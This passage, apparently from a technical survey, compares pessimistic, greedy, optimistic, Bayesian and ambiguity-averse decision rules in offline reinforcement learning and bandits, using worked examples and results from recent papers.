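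A regret rule for offline learning therefore needs some way to discount opportunities that the data say little about. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, add a penalty for this purpose. Their learner starts with a list of candidate functions, each giving a value for every action in every state on the assumption that the agent acts optimally afterwards. The data narrow the list to a set $\mathcal{F}$, and $\mathcal{M}$ contains every model whose optimal values are in $\mathcal{F}$. The learner then solves

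$$\min_{\rho}\,\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\;\Big[G(\rho,M) - \eta\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} D^{\pi_M}(f\,\|\,M)\Big].$$

Here $\rho$ is a randomised choice of policy, $G(\rho,M)$ is its average regret under model $M$, and $\pi_M$ is the best policy under $M$. $D$ measures how much a surviving function $f$ disagrees with $M$ about rewards and next-state values, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Liu and colleagues call the value of this game the offline robust decision-estimation coefficient.

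The penalty measures the disagreement at the states and actions that $\pi_M$ would visit. In online learning, the corresponding term uses the learner's own policy, because running that policy produces data that can test the model. An offline learner can't run a policy to collect such data. Using $\pi_M$ instead gives a large penalty to models whose best policies visit states and actions with little data.

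In the two-arm example, let $D$ be the squared difference between two estimates of an arm's mean, and let $\eta = 1$. The largest penalised regret is about 0.04 for A and 0.41 for B, so a learner that must pick one arm goes back to A. The model in which B is worth 1.34 now has little effect on the choice, because other surviving estimates of B's mean are as low as 0.26.

The guarantee follows because the maximum over models includes the true model, so the learned policy's loss is at most the value of the game plus $\eta$ times the true model's penalty. That penalty is usually $C/n$ up to other factors, where $C$ is the coverage ratio of the best policy and $n$ is the number of records. Liu and colleagues split the problem into estimating values and making a sound decision under the remaining uncertainty.

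Their lower bound shows that good estimates don't guarantee a good decision. At the start, an agent chooses between two actions whose average rewards are $1/2$ and $1/2 + \Delta$. The better action leads, through a large group of intermediate states, to a final state where a well-recorded action gives a reward of 1. The other leads to a final state where that action gives 0, one unrecorded action gives 1 and another gives −2. An agent with full knowledge would lose only $\Delta$ by making the wrong first choice. But the learner can't tell which unrecorded action gives 1, so it loses about 1.

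The data cover the best policy well, and the learner's list contains only four functions, including the correct one. Even so, getting the expected loss down to $\varepsilon$ takes at least on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\min\Big\{\sqrt{S},\;\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\Big\}$$

records, where $S$ is the number of states. The learner must either detect the small difference in reward, which takes about $1/\Delta^2$ records, or see the same intermediate state twice, which takes about $\sqrt{S}$. Some extra structure is therefore necessary. Liu and colleagues show that a clear gap between the best action and the rest is enough to keep the value of the game small, and so is an objective that penalises departures from a reference policy. In the second case they reduce the number of records needed from about $1/\varepsilon^4$ to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

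### Pessimism about policies and about values

The same paper distinguishes two procedures that are both called pessimism. Policy-centric pessimism is the maxmin rule over models described earlier. Value-centric pessimism finds the model whose best achievable value is lowest, then adopts the best policy for that model. Learners that keep a list of optimal value functions often use the second procedure, because the list gives the value of each model's best policy but generally not the values of other policies.

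Suppose there is one state with two actions, $x$ and $y$, and two value functions survive the data:

| | Value of $x$ | Value of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Function 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Policy-centric pessimism picks $x$, whose lowest value is 0.49. Value-centric pessimism compares the best value available under each function, 1 and 0.51, selects function 2 because its best value is lower, and so picks $y$. Choosing $y$ loses 1 relative to $x$ if function 1 is correct, whereas choosing $x$ loses only 0.02 relative to $y$ if function 2 is correct.

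The fault comes from swapping the order of the maximum and the minimum. A best response to the least favourable prior may have a terrible worst case, and value-centric pessimism has a similar flaw with a single model. Minimax regret and maxmin both pick $x$ in this example. Suppose instead that $x$ yields 1 in one model and 0 in the other, $y$ yields the reverse, and a third action yields 0.99 in both. Both rules then pick the third action, while value-centric pessimism can pick $x$ or $y$ and get 0.

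### Regret against a known baseline

Regret compares a policy with a different rival under each model. A designer can instead fix one reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, such as a hospital's ordinary practice, and solve

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{M}\,\big[J_M(\pi) - J_M(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

The reference policy always scores 0, so the chosen policy scores at least 0 and can't be worse than the reference if the true model is in the set. Jiang and Xie describe this property as desirable in industrial applications. The usual coverage guarantee still holds if the data also cover the reference policy, which they do automatically when that policy produced them.

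This version is unaffected by fixed bonuses, and adding an option doesn't change how it ranks the others. But it gives the reference policy a large advantage, because an agent leaves its baseline only for something better under every model. In the three-option example, an agent with Familiar as its baseline stays with Familiar, because Novel could be 35 units worse and Defer 25 units worse. An agent with Defer as its baseline stays with Defer. The choice of baseline is therefore very important, including for agents that would otherwise refuse to act.

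### Training on the situations with the most regret

Minimax regret can also guide training in a simulator, where the designer controls which situations the agent meets. One use is to counter goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated mouse that is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, a policy that goes to the corner scores almost as well as one that finds the cheese.

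They prove that ordinary training allows this failure. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the mazes separate the two goals, that policy can pursue the wrong goal in every maze. By contrast, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mixture of mazes. This is because the agent can see which maze it is in, so some policy has zero regret in all of them, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each. The agent in the three-option example can't see which model is true, so no policy has zero regret under every model.

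In practice, a second program searches for mazes with high regret and trains the agent on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. Agents given ordinary training pursued the wrong goal until the separating mazes made up about 10 per cent of the training data in two of the worlds, and about 1 per cent in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner world, all the regret-based methods succeeded when separating mazes made up 1 per cent of the data. When given the exact best score for each maze, the most advanced method succeeded in all three worlds at every non-zero share tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

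Usually nobody knows the best possible score. When the program estimated it from the agent's highest score so far, the same advanced method did worse than ordinary training in the most complex world, where mice collect keys to open chests. The agent was unlikely to score highly by chance in the mazes that mattered, so the program underestimated the regret there. The proof also assumes that the designer can generate the separating situations and reward the right behaviour in them, which may be the hardest part outside a grid world.

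The same experiments included maxmin training, where the second program searches for mazes with the lowest return. In most runs of the cheese world, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80 per cent of the mazes the program collected, compared with 18 per cent or fewer of the mazes it drew from. Every policy scores zero in an unsolvable maze, so the agent had nothing to learn from it, and the resulting policies did badly even with the cheese in its usual corner. A search that estimates regret accurately would not favour these mazes, because their regret is zero.

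## What performance guarantees prove about pessimism

The guarantee for the lower-confidence-bound rule limits its loss to twice the best arm's margin, but it doesn't show that other rules do worse. To compare rules, theorists treat each learning algorithm as an option and each problem it might face as a model, then calculate the algorithm's expected regret on each problem. Xiao and colleagues did this for bandits in 2021, and their results support pessimism much less than the earlier guarantees might suggest.

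### Every attitude has the same worst case

Suppose there are $k$ arms with mean rewards between 0 and 1, and arm $i$ has $n_i$ records. As before, $\hat R(i)$ is the arm's average recorded reward. Xiao and colleagues study rules that pick the arm with the highest

$$\hat R(i) + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

Let $\beta = \sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)}$. Setting $\alpha = -\beta$ gives the lower-confidence-bound rule, $\alpha = 0$ gives the greedy rule, and $\alpha = \beta$ gives an optimistic rule that picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound. Online learners use this optimistic rule to explore.

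Let $n_{\min}$ be the number of records for the least-sampled arm. No rule of any kind can guarantee an expected regret below $c/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $c$ is a constant. With a suitable $\delta$, every $\alpha$ from $-\beta$ to $\beta$ guarantees a regret of at most

$$12\sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}.$$

The pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules all achieve the best possible rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. This is because each estimate is probably within one margin of the truth, and the adjustment moves it by at most one more. Picking the highest adjusted estimate therefore loses at most four times the margin of the least-sampled arm, whether the adjustment goes up or down.

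This criterion is too coarse to distinguish the rules. Both can err on the least-sampled arm, the optimist by picking it when it is bad and the pessimist by rejecting it when it is good. The bound is also loose. With 100 arms, it falls below 1, the largest possible regret, only once every arm has about 770 records.

Other theorists have proved that pessimism is close to minimax optimal, but only for a narrower class of problems. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, explain that Rashidinejad and colleagues fixed the coverage ratio in their analysis and Xiao and colleagues did not. Fixing the ratio excludes problems where the best arm is almost missing from the data. The results are therefore consistent, and the case for pessimism depends on assuming that the data cover a good policy.

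The picture is similar when decisions take several steps. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, study data from a policy that someone fixed in advance. With $A$ actions, $S$ states and $H$ steps, a learner can need on the order of

$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, even if the data come from the most informative fixed policy. For ten choices among three drugs and plenty of states, that is $59{,}049/\varepsilon^2$. Both pessimistic planning and greedy planning on an estimated model come close to this limit, and the paper expects neither to have a major advantage in the worst case.

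### Where pessimism wins and where it loses

The rules can behave very differently on a particular problem. Number the arms from best to worst, let $\Delta_i$ be how far arm $i$ falls short of the best arm, and let $m(i)$ be its margin. Apart from a small extra term, Xiao and colleagues' bounds on expected regret are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{pessimistic:}\quad & \min_i\big[\Delta_i + 2\,m(i)\big],\\
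\text{greedy:}\quad & \min_i\big[\Delta_i + m(i) + \max_{j>i} m(j)\big],\\
\text{optimistic:}\quad & \min_i\big[\Delta_i + 2\max_{j>i} m(j)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The pessimistic rule needs plenty of data on one good arm. The optimistic rule needs plenty of data on every arm that is worse than some good arm, so that it can eliminate those arms. The greedy rule's bound is small only if both conditions hold.

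For example, suppose five arms have a mean reward of 0.8 and five have a mean of 0.2, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. One group has 10,000 records per arm and the other has one record per arm. With $\delta = 0.05$, the expected regrets are about:

| Well-sampled arms | Pessimistic | Greedy | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five good arms | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| The five bad arms | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

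If the data cover the good arms, the pessimist picks one of them and the optimist picks a bad arm with almost no data. If the data cover only the bad arms, the pessimist picks one of those even though the data show it is poor, because the single record for each good arm can't overcome a margin of more than 3.

Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 100 arms, whose means were spread evenly from about 0 to 1. They ran each rule 500 times on each problem. The pessimistic rule did best when 30 per cent of the data came from either the best arm or the tenth-best arm and the rest was spread evenly. The optimistic rule did best when only 0.01 per cent of the data came from the best arm, or when the ten best arms were all very rare in the data.

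They then asked which situation is more common. Suppose someone picks $m$ of the $k$ arms at random and collects unlimited data on those and one record on each of the rest. The pessimistic rule has a better bound than the optimistic rule with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}.$$

This is one half for two arms with one covered, and 99.6 per cent for ten arms with five covered. The pessimist's bound depends on the best covered arm and the optimist's on the worst uncovered arm, so the optimist's bound is better only if the covered arms are exactly the $m$ worst.

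This result compares upper bounds, which could be misleading, but the simulations agree with it. With two arms, the pessimistic and optimistic rules each did best on half the problems. As the number of arms grew, with a half or a quarter of them well sampled, the share of problems where pessimism did best quickly approached 1. This happens because a pessimist chooses among the well-sampled arms, which it can compare accurately, while an optimist can barely tell its options apart. If ten arms have means of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and a random five are well sampled, the best of those five has a mean of about 0.92 on average. An optimist choosing among the other five, with one record of each, averages about 0.65.

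This defence of pessimism is slightly odd because it averages over coverage patterns with a uniform prior. Someone who refuses to put a prior on models because the evidence doesn't supply one should have the same qualms about a prior on datasets. A better argument would use facts about where data come from. Doctors and engineers usually try to act well, so their records probably contain many good actions. But not every log does, and the standard benchmarks may exaggerate how many do. In their paper on passive data collection, Xiao and colleagues report that promising benchmark results almost always come from datasets collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. They consider this setup unrealistic and argue that it steers researchers towards methods that exploit it, such as pessimism.

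### Weighting problems by their difficulty

In online learning, theorists can often find an algorithm that does about as well on every problem as any sensible algorithm could. Xiao and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists offline. They consider two arms with normal noise, and count a rule as sensible if its worst-case regret is within some constant factor of the minimum. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which its regret exceeds that of the best sensible rule by a factor of at least

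$$\frac{n_{\min}}{n_{\min}+4}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\kappa^2}{4}+\frac{\kappa\sqrt{n_{\min}}}{4}\Big),$$

where $\kappa$ is positive and grows with the constant that defines "sensible". The factor increases without limit as the data grow.

The proof compares each algorithm with rules that are biased towards one arm. Suppose each arm has 100 records and the arms' means differ by 0.3. A neutral rule, which picks the arm with the higher average, is wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. A rule biased towards arm 1, which picks arm 2 only when arm 2's average is more than 0.2 higher, is wrong 0.02 per cent of the time if arm 1 is better and 24 per cent of the time if arm 2 is better. No rule can do as well as this one when arm 1 is better and also as well as the oppositely biased rule when arm 2 is better.

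The theorem is about ratios, though, which can make the differences seem more serious than they are. In this example, the neutral rule's expected regret is only about 0.005. That is eighty times the biased rule's regret, but only because the latter is almost zero.

Since neither criterion can rank the rules, Xiao and colleagues propose another, which divides the regret on each problem by how hard it is to predict the best achievable value there. For a problem $\theta$, let $E^*(\theta)$ be the smallest expected error in estimating the best arm's mean, when the estimator is told which arm is best. (They allow only estimators whose worst-case error is within a constant factor of the minimum.) The score of a rule is then

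$$\sup_{\theta}\;\frac{\text{expected regret on }\theta}{E^*(\theta)}.$$

With $n$ records in total, the pessimistic rule's score is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log n}$. For the greedy and optimistic rules, the score grows faster than any constant multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$ on some sequences of datasets.

In the ten-arm example, when the data cover the good arms, an average of 10,000 records is typically off by about 0.008. The greedy rule's regret of 0.48 is 60 times that, so the rule scores badly under the criterion. When each good arm has a single record, that record is typically off by about 0.8. The pessimist's regret of 0.59 is smaller than that, so it is acceptable under the criterion.

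This explains what pessimism is good at but is a weak reason to adopt it. The pessimistic rule's guarantee is proportional to the uncertainty about the best arm, and the criterion divides by roughly that uncertainty. Dividing instead by the largest uncertainty about any worse arm would favour the optimistic rule for the same reason. Xiao and colleagues describe their result as only a characterization of pessimism. To prefer their weighting, a designer needs a reason to care most about problems where there is little uncertainty about the best arm.

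### The optimizer's curse

A different argument for pessimism concerns the accuracy of an agent's predictions. As in the earlier example with a hundred worthless arms, the highest of several unbiased estimates is too high on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. If ten options are equally good and each estimate has normal noise with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.5 on average, so an agent that picks that option will usually get less than it predicted.

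Subtracting a margin from each estimate can remove the disappointment, but it changes the choice only if the margins differ. If all ten options have the same number of records, the margins are equal and the choice stays the same. A Bayesian can instead move each estimate towards the prior mean. If the prior correctly describes how the true values vary, the resulting predictions are right on average, even for the chosen option.

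Li and colleagues use large-deviations theory, which studies how quickly the probability of a rare error falls as data accumulate, to determine how much pessimism accurate prediction requires. Their worst-case estimate, described earlier, is the least conservative one for which the chance of disappointment falls at a chosen exponential rate. The result holds even if the data are a single run of correlated events from an unknown policy, and it applies to estimating the best achievable reward as well as evaluating one policy. The calculation is NP-hard in general, so no fast exact method is expected to work for every case.

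The right form of pessimism depends on how fast the designer requires the probability of disappointment to fall. Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Bennouna and Van Parys on simpler problems with independent samples. In that setting, if the probability must fall exponentially, the best estimate is a worst case over a relative-entropy ball. If it can fall more slowly, the best estimate is the ordinary one with a penalty for variance, and if it must fall faster, a stricter worst case is best.

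These theorems are good evidence for using pessimistic estimates when someone needs a figure to rely on, such as the minimum benefit of a treatment. They are much weaker evidence about what to choose. In the ten-arm example where the data cover only bad arms, the pessimist expects at least 0.18 from its chosen arm and gets 0.2 on average, so its lower bound holds, but it has missed 0.6.

### When the agent can keep learning

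So far the agent has made one choice and learned nothing afterwards. Sentenac and colleagues consider a learner that starts with a fixed dataset, then acts for $T$ rounds and observes a reward in each. They measure its total regret against the best arm and its shortfall against the logging policy, which picks arms in the same proportions as the data.

Suppose one of two arms has 9,900 records and the other has 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the pessimistic and optimistic rules both have a worst-case regret of about 0.1 in a single round. But the pessimistic rule's worst shortfall relative to the logging policy is about 0.01, compared with about 0.1 for the optimistic rule. So pessimism is better at preserving the logging policy's performance when only one round is left.

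Over a million rounds, the ranking reverses. The optimist's worst-case total regret grows like $\sqrt{kT}$, about 1,400 here. The pessimist's grows like $T/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, about 100,000, because it can reject the arm with less data at the start and never try it again. In general, Sentenac and colleagues find that pessimism does better on both measures when the horizon is short compared with the dataset and the data are uneven, while optimism does better when the horizon is much longer than the dataset or the data cover all arms equally.

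Their own algorithm uses an exploration budget to switch between optimism and pessimism. Let $b$ be the average margin of the arms, weighted by each arm's share of the data. The algorithm sets a benchmark equal to the best lower confidence bound at the start minus $\alpha b$, where $\alpha$ is a new setting that controls how freely it explores. Every pessimistic choice adds $\alpha b$ to the budget, and exploring an arm uses up some of the budget if that arm's lower bound is below the benchmark. The algorithm picks the optimistic arm when the budget is large enough and the pessimistic arm otherwise. The budget also includes what pessimistic choices could add in the remaining rounds, so a long horizon lets the algorithm explore early.

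If the number of rounds $T$ is known, the shortfall against the logging policy after $t$ rounds is at most $(1+\alpha)\,t\,b$, with high probability. The regret against the best arm is at most about the optimistic rule's bound plus a term proportional to $1/\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the pessimistic rule, and raising it brings the algorithm closer to the optimistic one. If $T$ is unknown, the algorithm starts with a guess of two rounds and doubles the guess each time the run exceeds it. How pessimistic an agent should be therefore depends on how long it will act, as well as on its evidence.

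### A neutral agent that explores

An ambiguity-neutral agent doesn't need a separate rule for exploring, because averaging over models accounts for what it could learn. Suppose the agent in the three-option example chooses ten times under the same model and sees each payoff without noise. Taking Familiar once reveals which model is true, so the agent can choose the best option in the other nine rounds. This earns 970 in total under model 1 and 440 under model 2, while always deferring earns 450 under both. A neutral agent therefore tries Familiar whenever the probability of model 1 is above 0.02, whereas in a single choice it would defer at any probability below 0.29. A maxmin agent that admits both models always defers, because trying Familiar would earn 10 units less under model 2.

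Ni and colleagues apply this idea to offline learning in a method called NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It starts from a posterior $P_D$ over models, meaning the probabilities after updating on the data, and looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P_D}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

The policy can use everything the agent has observed since deployment, so the agent can adapt as it learns which model is likely to be true. Ni and colleagues credit this formulation to 2022 work by Ghosh and colleagues, whose practical algorithm reintroduced pessimism.

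The first test of the idea used a bandit with two arms and 100 rounds. Arm 0 pays 1 unit half the time, and the dataset contains only arm 0. A group of neural networks were trained to predict the rewards, and the spread of their predictions served as the posterior. The predictions were close together for arm 0 and about ten times as spread out for arm 1. A conservative agent that subtracts a large enough penalty for this spread always picks arm 0. The Bayesian agent tries arm 1 for a while and then settles on the arm that seems better. It did slightly worse than the conservative agent when arm 1 was worse than arm 0, and clearly better when arm 1 was better.

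The potential gain from exploring is much larger than the potential loss. If arm 1 pays 0.2 on average, trying it ten times loses 3 units out of the 50 that arm 0 would earn over the whole run. If arm 1 pays 0.8, an agent that sticks with it earns 30 more than arm 0 would. Minimax regret also favors exploring, because never trying arm 1 risks a regret of 50, while trying it ten times and keeping the better-looking arm risks about 5.

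Ni and colleagues also prove that there are a dataset, a set of models and a posterior for which the Bayesian policy beats the worst-case policy by a definite margin. The result requires the posterior to include the true model. Because it proves only that such a case exists, it doesn't show that neutrality is better in general, just as the ten-arm example doesn't show that pessimism is.

Larger problems are harder because removing the penalties brings back the inflated value estimates that pessimism was meant to prevent. NEUBAY counters this by training on long imagined runs. An estimate based on $H$ imagined steps combines the predicted rewards for those steps with $\gamma^H$ times a value estimate for the final state. That value estimate is usually the inflated part. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it keeps 95 per cent of its weight after 5 steps but only 8 per cent after 250. NEUBAY uses 100 neural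 networks as its posterior, keeps to one network throughout each run, and stops the run if the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. When Ni and colleagues shortened the runs with a stricter cutoff, scores fell to nearly zero on 16 datasets.

They tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets from simulated robots. On the usual scale, 100 is roughly expert performance:

| Task | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
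|---|---|---|---|
| Running, hopping and walking (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Running, hopping and walking (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Ant in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

(For the last two tasks, the comparison is with the best conservative method that also learns a model.) NEUBAY's average is lower in every row, but it set new best scores on 7 individual datasets, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin. Its results depended heavily on the type of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage.

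Comparing whole methods mixes the effect of pessimism with the effects of many other design choices. Ni and colleagues added penalties of different sizes to NEUBAY and left the rest unchanged. On the D4RL running, hopping and walking tasks, a small penalty made almost no difference to the average score, and the largest cut it from 80.1 to 57.4. Heavy penalties significantly lowered scores on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets, but on one medium-quality hopping dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalty varied between datasets, so these experiments don't support using the same degree of pessimism, or none, on every dataset.

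It is also unclear how much of NEUBAY's performance comes from learning after deployment. A version without memory scored 75.8 on the D4RL tasks, compared with 80.1 for the full version, and did slightly better than the full version on the NeoRL tasks. But in the maze tasks where NEUBAY succeeded at all, removing the memory cut the average score from 43.2 to 1.3. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which a truly offline learner couldn't do. This is common practice, and the methods they compare against do it too.

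NEUBAY needs a usable posterior, and reducing the number of networks from 100 to 5 lowered its D4RL average to 65.9. Even with many networks, the predictions about an arm with no data depend on the networks' design and random starting values, so they act as a prior that nobody chose. If the networks had all happened to predict a low reward for arm 1 in the bandit, the agent might never have tried it.

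The agent must also be able to explore safely after deployment. A bad pull in the bandit loses at most one unit, and the next round starts afresh. But if a single action can do permanent damage, the agent may have no later rounds in which to use what it learned. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for settings that allow an agent to adapt during use, and suggest restoring the penalties where safety is critical.

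## Attitudes between neutrality and the worst case

The best penalty in Ni and colleagues' experiments varied between datasets, so a designer may want an agent that is somewhat pessimistic but doesn't always plan for the worst. Economists have several decision rules for such agents. The rules drop different axioms, so agents that follow them react differently when the stakes change or when they can hedge.

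### Mixing the worst case with the best

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring an option by a weighted average of its worst and best results. With a set of priors $C$ and a weight $\alpha$ on the worst case, the modern version, called α-maxmin, gives option $d$ the score

$$\alpha\min_{P\in C}U(d,P) + (1-\alpha)\max_{P\in C}U(d,P).$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives maxmin. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) uses the rule because it requires only a set of priors, not a further prior or penalty defined on that set.

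In the three-option example with every $p$ admissible, Familiar scores $70 - 35\alpha$, Novel $100 - 100\alpha$ and Defer 45. The agent chooses Novel when $\alpha$ is below about 0.46, Familiar when it is between about 0.46 and 0.71, and Defer when it is higher. Since no option does better under model 2 than under model 1, the agent chooses like a Bayesian with $p = 1-\alpha$.

This similarity disappears when different options do well under different models. Suppose there are three models, every prior is admissible and $\alpha$ is 0.9, so the worst case gets nine tenths of the weight. A bet that pays 100 under model 1 and nothing otherwise scores 10, and so does the same bet on model 2. An even mixture of the two bets is worth 50 under models 1 and 2 and 0 under model 3, so it scores only 5. The agent therefore prefers either bet to the mixture, even though the mixture hedges between them.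 This violates uncertainty aversion, the axiom that α-maxmin gives up. The rule keeps certainty independence, and *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2004) provides axioms for it.

For a bandit with a separate confidence interval for each arm, the score is

$$\hat R(a) + (1-2\alpha)\,m(a).$$

This is the lower-confidence-bound rule when $\alpha$ is 1, the greedy rule when it is ½ and the optimistic rule when it is 0. The family of rules that Xiao and colleagues compared is therefore α-maxmin over a box of models. In the earlier two-arm example, the learner picks arm B if $\alpha$ is below about 0.75 and arm A if it is above.

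### Admitting every prior at a cost

A maxmin agent with the range 0.3 to 0.7 takes $p = 0.3$ fully into account and ignores $p = 0.29$. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, remove this sharp edge. Their variational preferences admit every prior $P$ but add a cost $c(P)$, which is higher for priors that the agent takes less seriously:

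$$V(f) = \min_{P}\Big[\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)) + c(P)\Big].$$

The decision rule is maxmin if the penalty is zero for priors inside a set and infinite for priors outside it, and expected utility if the penalty is infinite for every prior but one.

The rule replaces certainty independence with a weaker axiom. Suppose an agent compares $f$ and $g$ after mixing each with the same constant act in the same proportions. Replacing that constant act with another must not change the ranking, but changing the proportions may. Adding 10 units to every payoff therefore never affects the choice, but dividing every payoff by 10 can.

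The axioms leave the cost function open. Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences use relative entropy from a base prior $\pi_0$, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. The worst prior for an option $d$ is then easy to find: multiply each model's base probability by $e^{-U(d\mid\theta)/\lambda}$ and rescale, which shifts probability towards the models where $d$ does badly. Substituting this prior back in gives

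$$-\lambda\log\sum_\theta \pi_0(\theta)\,e^{-U(d\mid\theta)/\lambda}.$$

A large $\lambda$ makes the agent nearly neutral, and a small one brings it close to the worst case. With a base prior of $p = 0.7$ and $\lambda = 50$:

| Option | Expected utility at $p = 0.7$ | Worst $p$ after the cost | Multiplier value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 59.5 | 0.54 | 56.7 |
| Novel | 70 | 0.24 | 46.5 |
| Defer | 45 | 0.70 | 45 |

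The neutral agent chooses Novel, while this one chooses Familiar. With the same base prior, Novel is the best choice only if $\lambda$ is above about 98, and Defer is best only if $\lambda$ is below about 8.6.

Dividing all the payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\lambda$ by ten, so the agent in the table would switch to Novel. A maxmin agent's choice wouldn't change. An engineer who tunes $\lambda$ on one scale of rewards can't assume that the same value will produce the same caution on another.

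Strzalecki (2008), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, found that three of Savage's axioms single out relative entropy within the variational family: the sure-thing principle, an axiom about comparing the likelihood of events, and a technical continuity condition. Maccheroni and colleagues had doubted that any meaningful axioms would do this.

Whether a multiplier agent is averse to ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense depends on what its designer treats as a state. Ellsberg's respondents broke the sure-thing principle by preferring bet I to II and bet IV to III. A multiplier agent can't have both preferences if the states are the colours of the ball. It can if the states are the possible compositions of the urn, because the chance of winning bet I is then the same in every state, and so is the chance of winning bet IV.

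### A concave function of each model's result

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep a single prior $\pi$ over models but apply an increasing function $\varphi$ to each model's expected utility before averaging:

$$V(d) = \sum_\theta \pi(\theta)\,\varphi\big(U(d\mid\theta)\big).$$

If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the agent is ambiguity-neutral. If it is concave, a loss under one model lowers the score more than an equal gain under an equally likely model raises it.

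If $\varphi$ is the square root and $p$ is 0.7, Familiar scores $0.7\sqrt{70} + 0.3\sqrt{35}$, or about 7.63, which is equivalent to getting 58 for certain. Novel scores 7, equivalent to getting 49 for certain. The agent therefore takes Familiar, while a neutral agent with the same prior takes Novel. The first agent defers if $p$ is below 0.32 and takes Novel if $p$ is above 0.78. The neutral agent's thresholds are 0.29 and 0.54.

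Their 2002 working paper derives the rule from three assumptions. The first two are that the agent maximises expected utility both when it chooses between lotteries with known odds and when it bets on which model is true, though its attitude to risk may differ between the two. The third is that it values an option the same as a bet that pays, under each model, the certain amount it considers as good as the option under that model. The function $\varphi$ is concave when the agent dislikes uncertainty about models more than it dislikes risk with known odds.

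Smooth ambiguity generally violates even the weaker form of certainty independence. If every payoff in the example rises by 100, the square-root agent switches from Familiar to Novel. People may behave like this. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (Ozbek, 2026) cites a 2019 experiment by Baillon and Placido in which ambiguity aversion tended to fall as people became better off. Such behavior is less attractive in a machine whose rewards have an arbitrary zero point. The exponential function $\varphi(x) = -e^{-x/\lambda}$ avoids this problem and leads to the same choices as multiplier preferences. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, these choices approach maxmin over all models with positive prior probability.

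Borgonovo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity*, show that the general rule can also be written as a worst-case (maxmin) problem over priors, so an investor can solve an ordinary Bayesian problem with a distorted prior. In the three-option example, a square-root agent that can randomise takes Familiar 59 per cent of the time and Novel the rest of the time. Its distorted prior is $p = 7/13$, at which a neutral agent is indifferent between the two.

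### Strict and soft pessimism in offline learning

In an appendix, Ni and colleagues sort offline algorithms by whether they apply a strict worst case or a softer one. The strict group includes BCQ, BEAR, EMaQ and IQL, which estimate the next state's value from recorded actions only. Ni and colleagues derive a set of models for these methods, and every model in it matches the data wherever there are data. An unrecorded action can have any reward in the permitted range and leads to a dead end, where every later reward can also be anything in that range. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, an unrecorded action is therefore worth −100 in the worst case. This set is bizarre as a statement of belief, because it implies certainty that every unrecorded action leads to a dead end. It makes more sense as a ban on unrecorded actions.

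RAMBO, another strict method, trains its policy against an adversarial model that has to stay close to the recorded transitions on average.

The soft group includes MOPO, MOReL, CBOP and MOBILE. These subtract $\lambda\,U(s,a)$ from the value of an imagined step, where $U$ now measures uncertainty, such as the disagreement between several learned models. To connect this with decision theory, Ni and colleagues start from a worst case with a limit on how far the model may diverge from the truth, then replace the limit with a price on divergence. If the measure of divergence is relative entropy, the result is the exponential formula. For large $\lambda$ it is approximately

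$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[V] - \frac{\operatorname{Var}[V]}{2\lambda},$$

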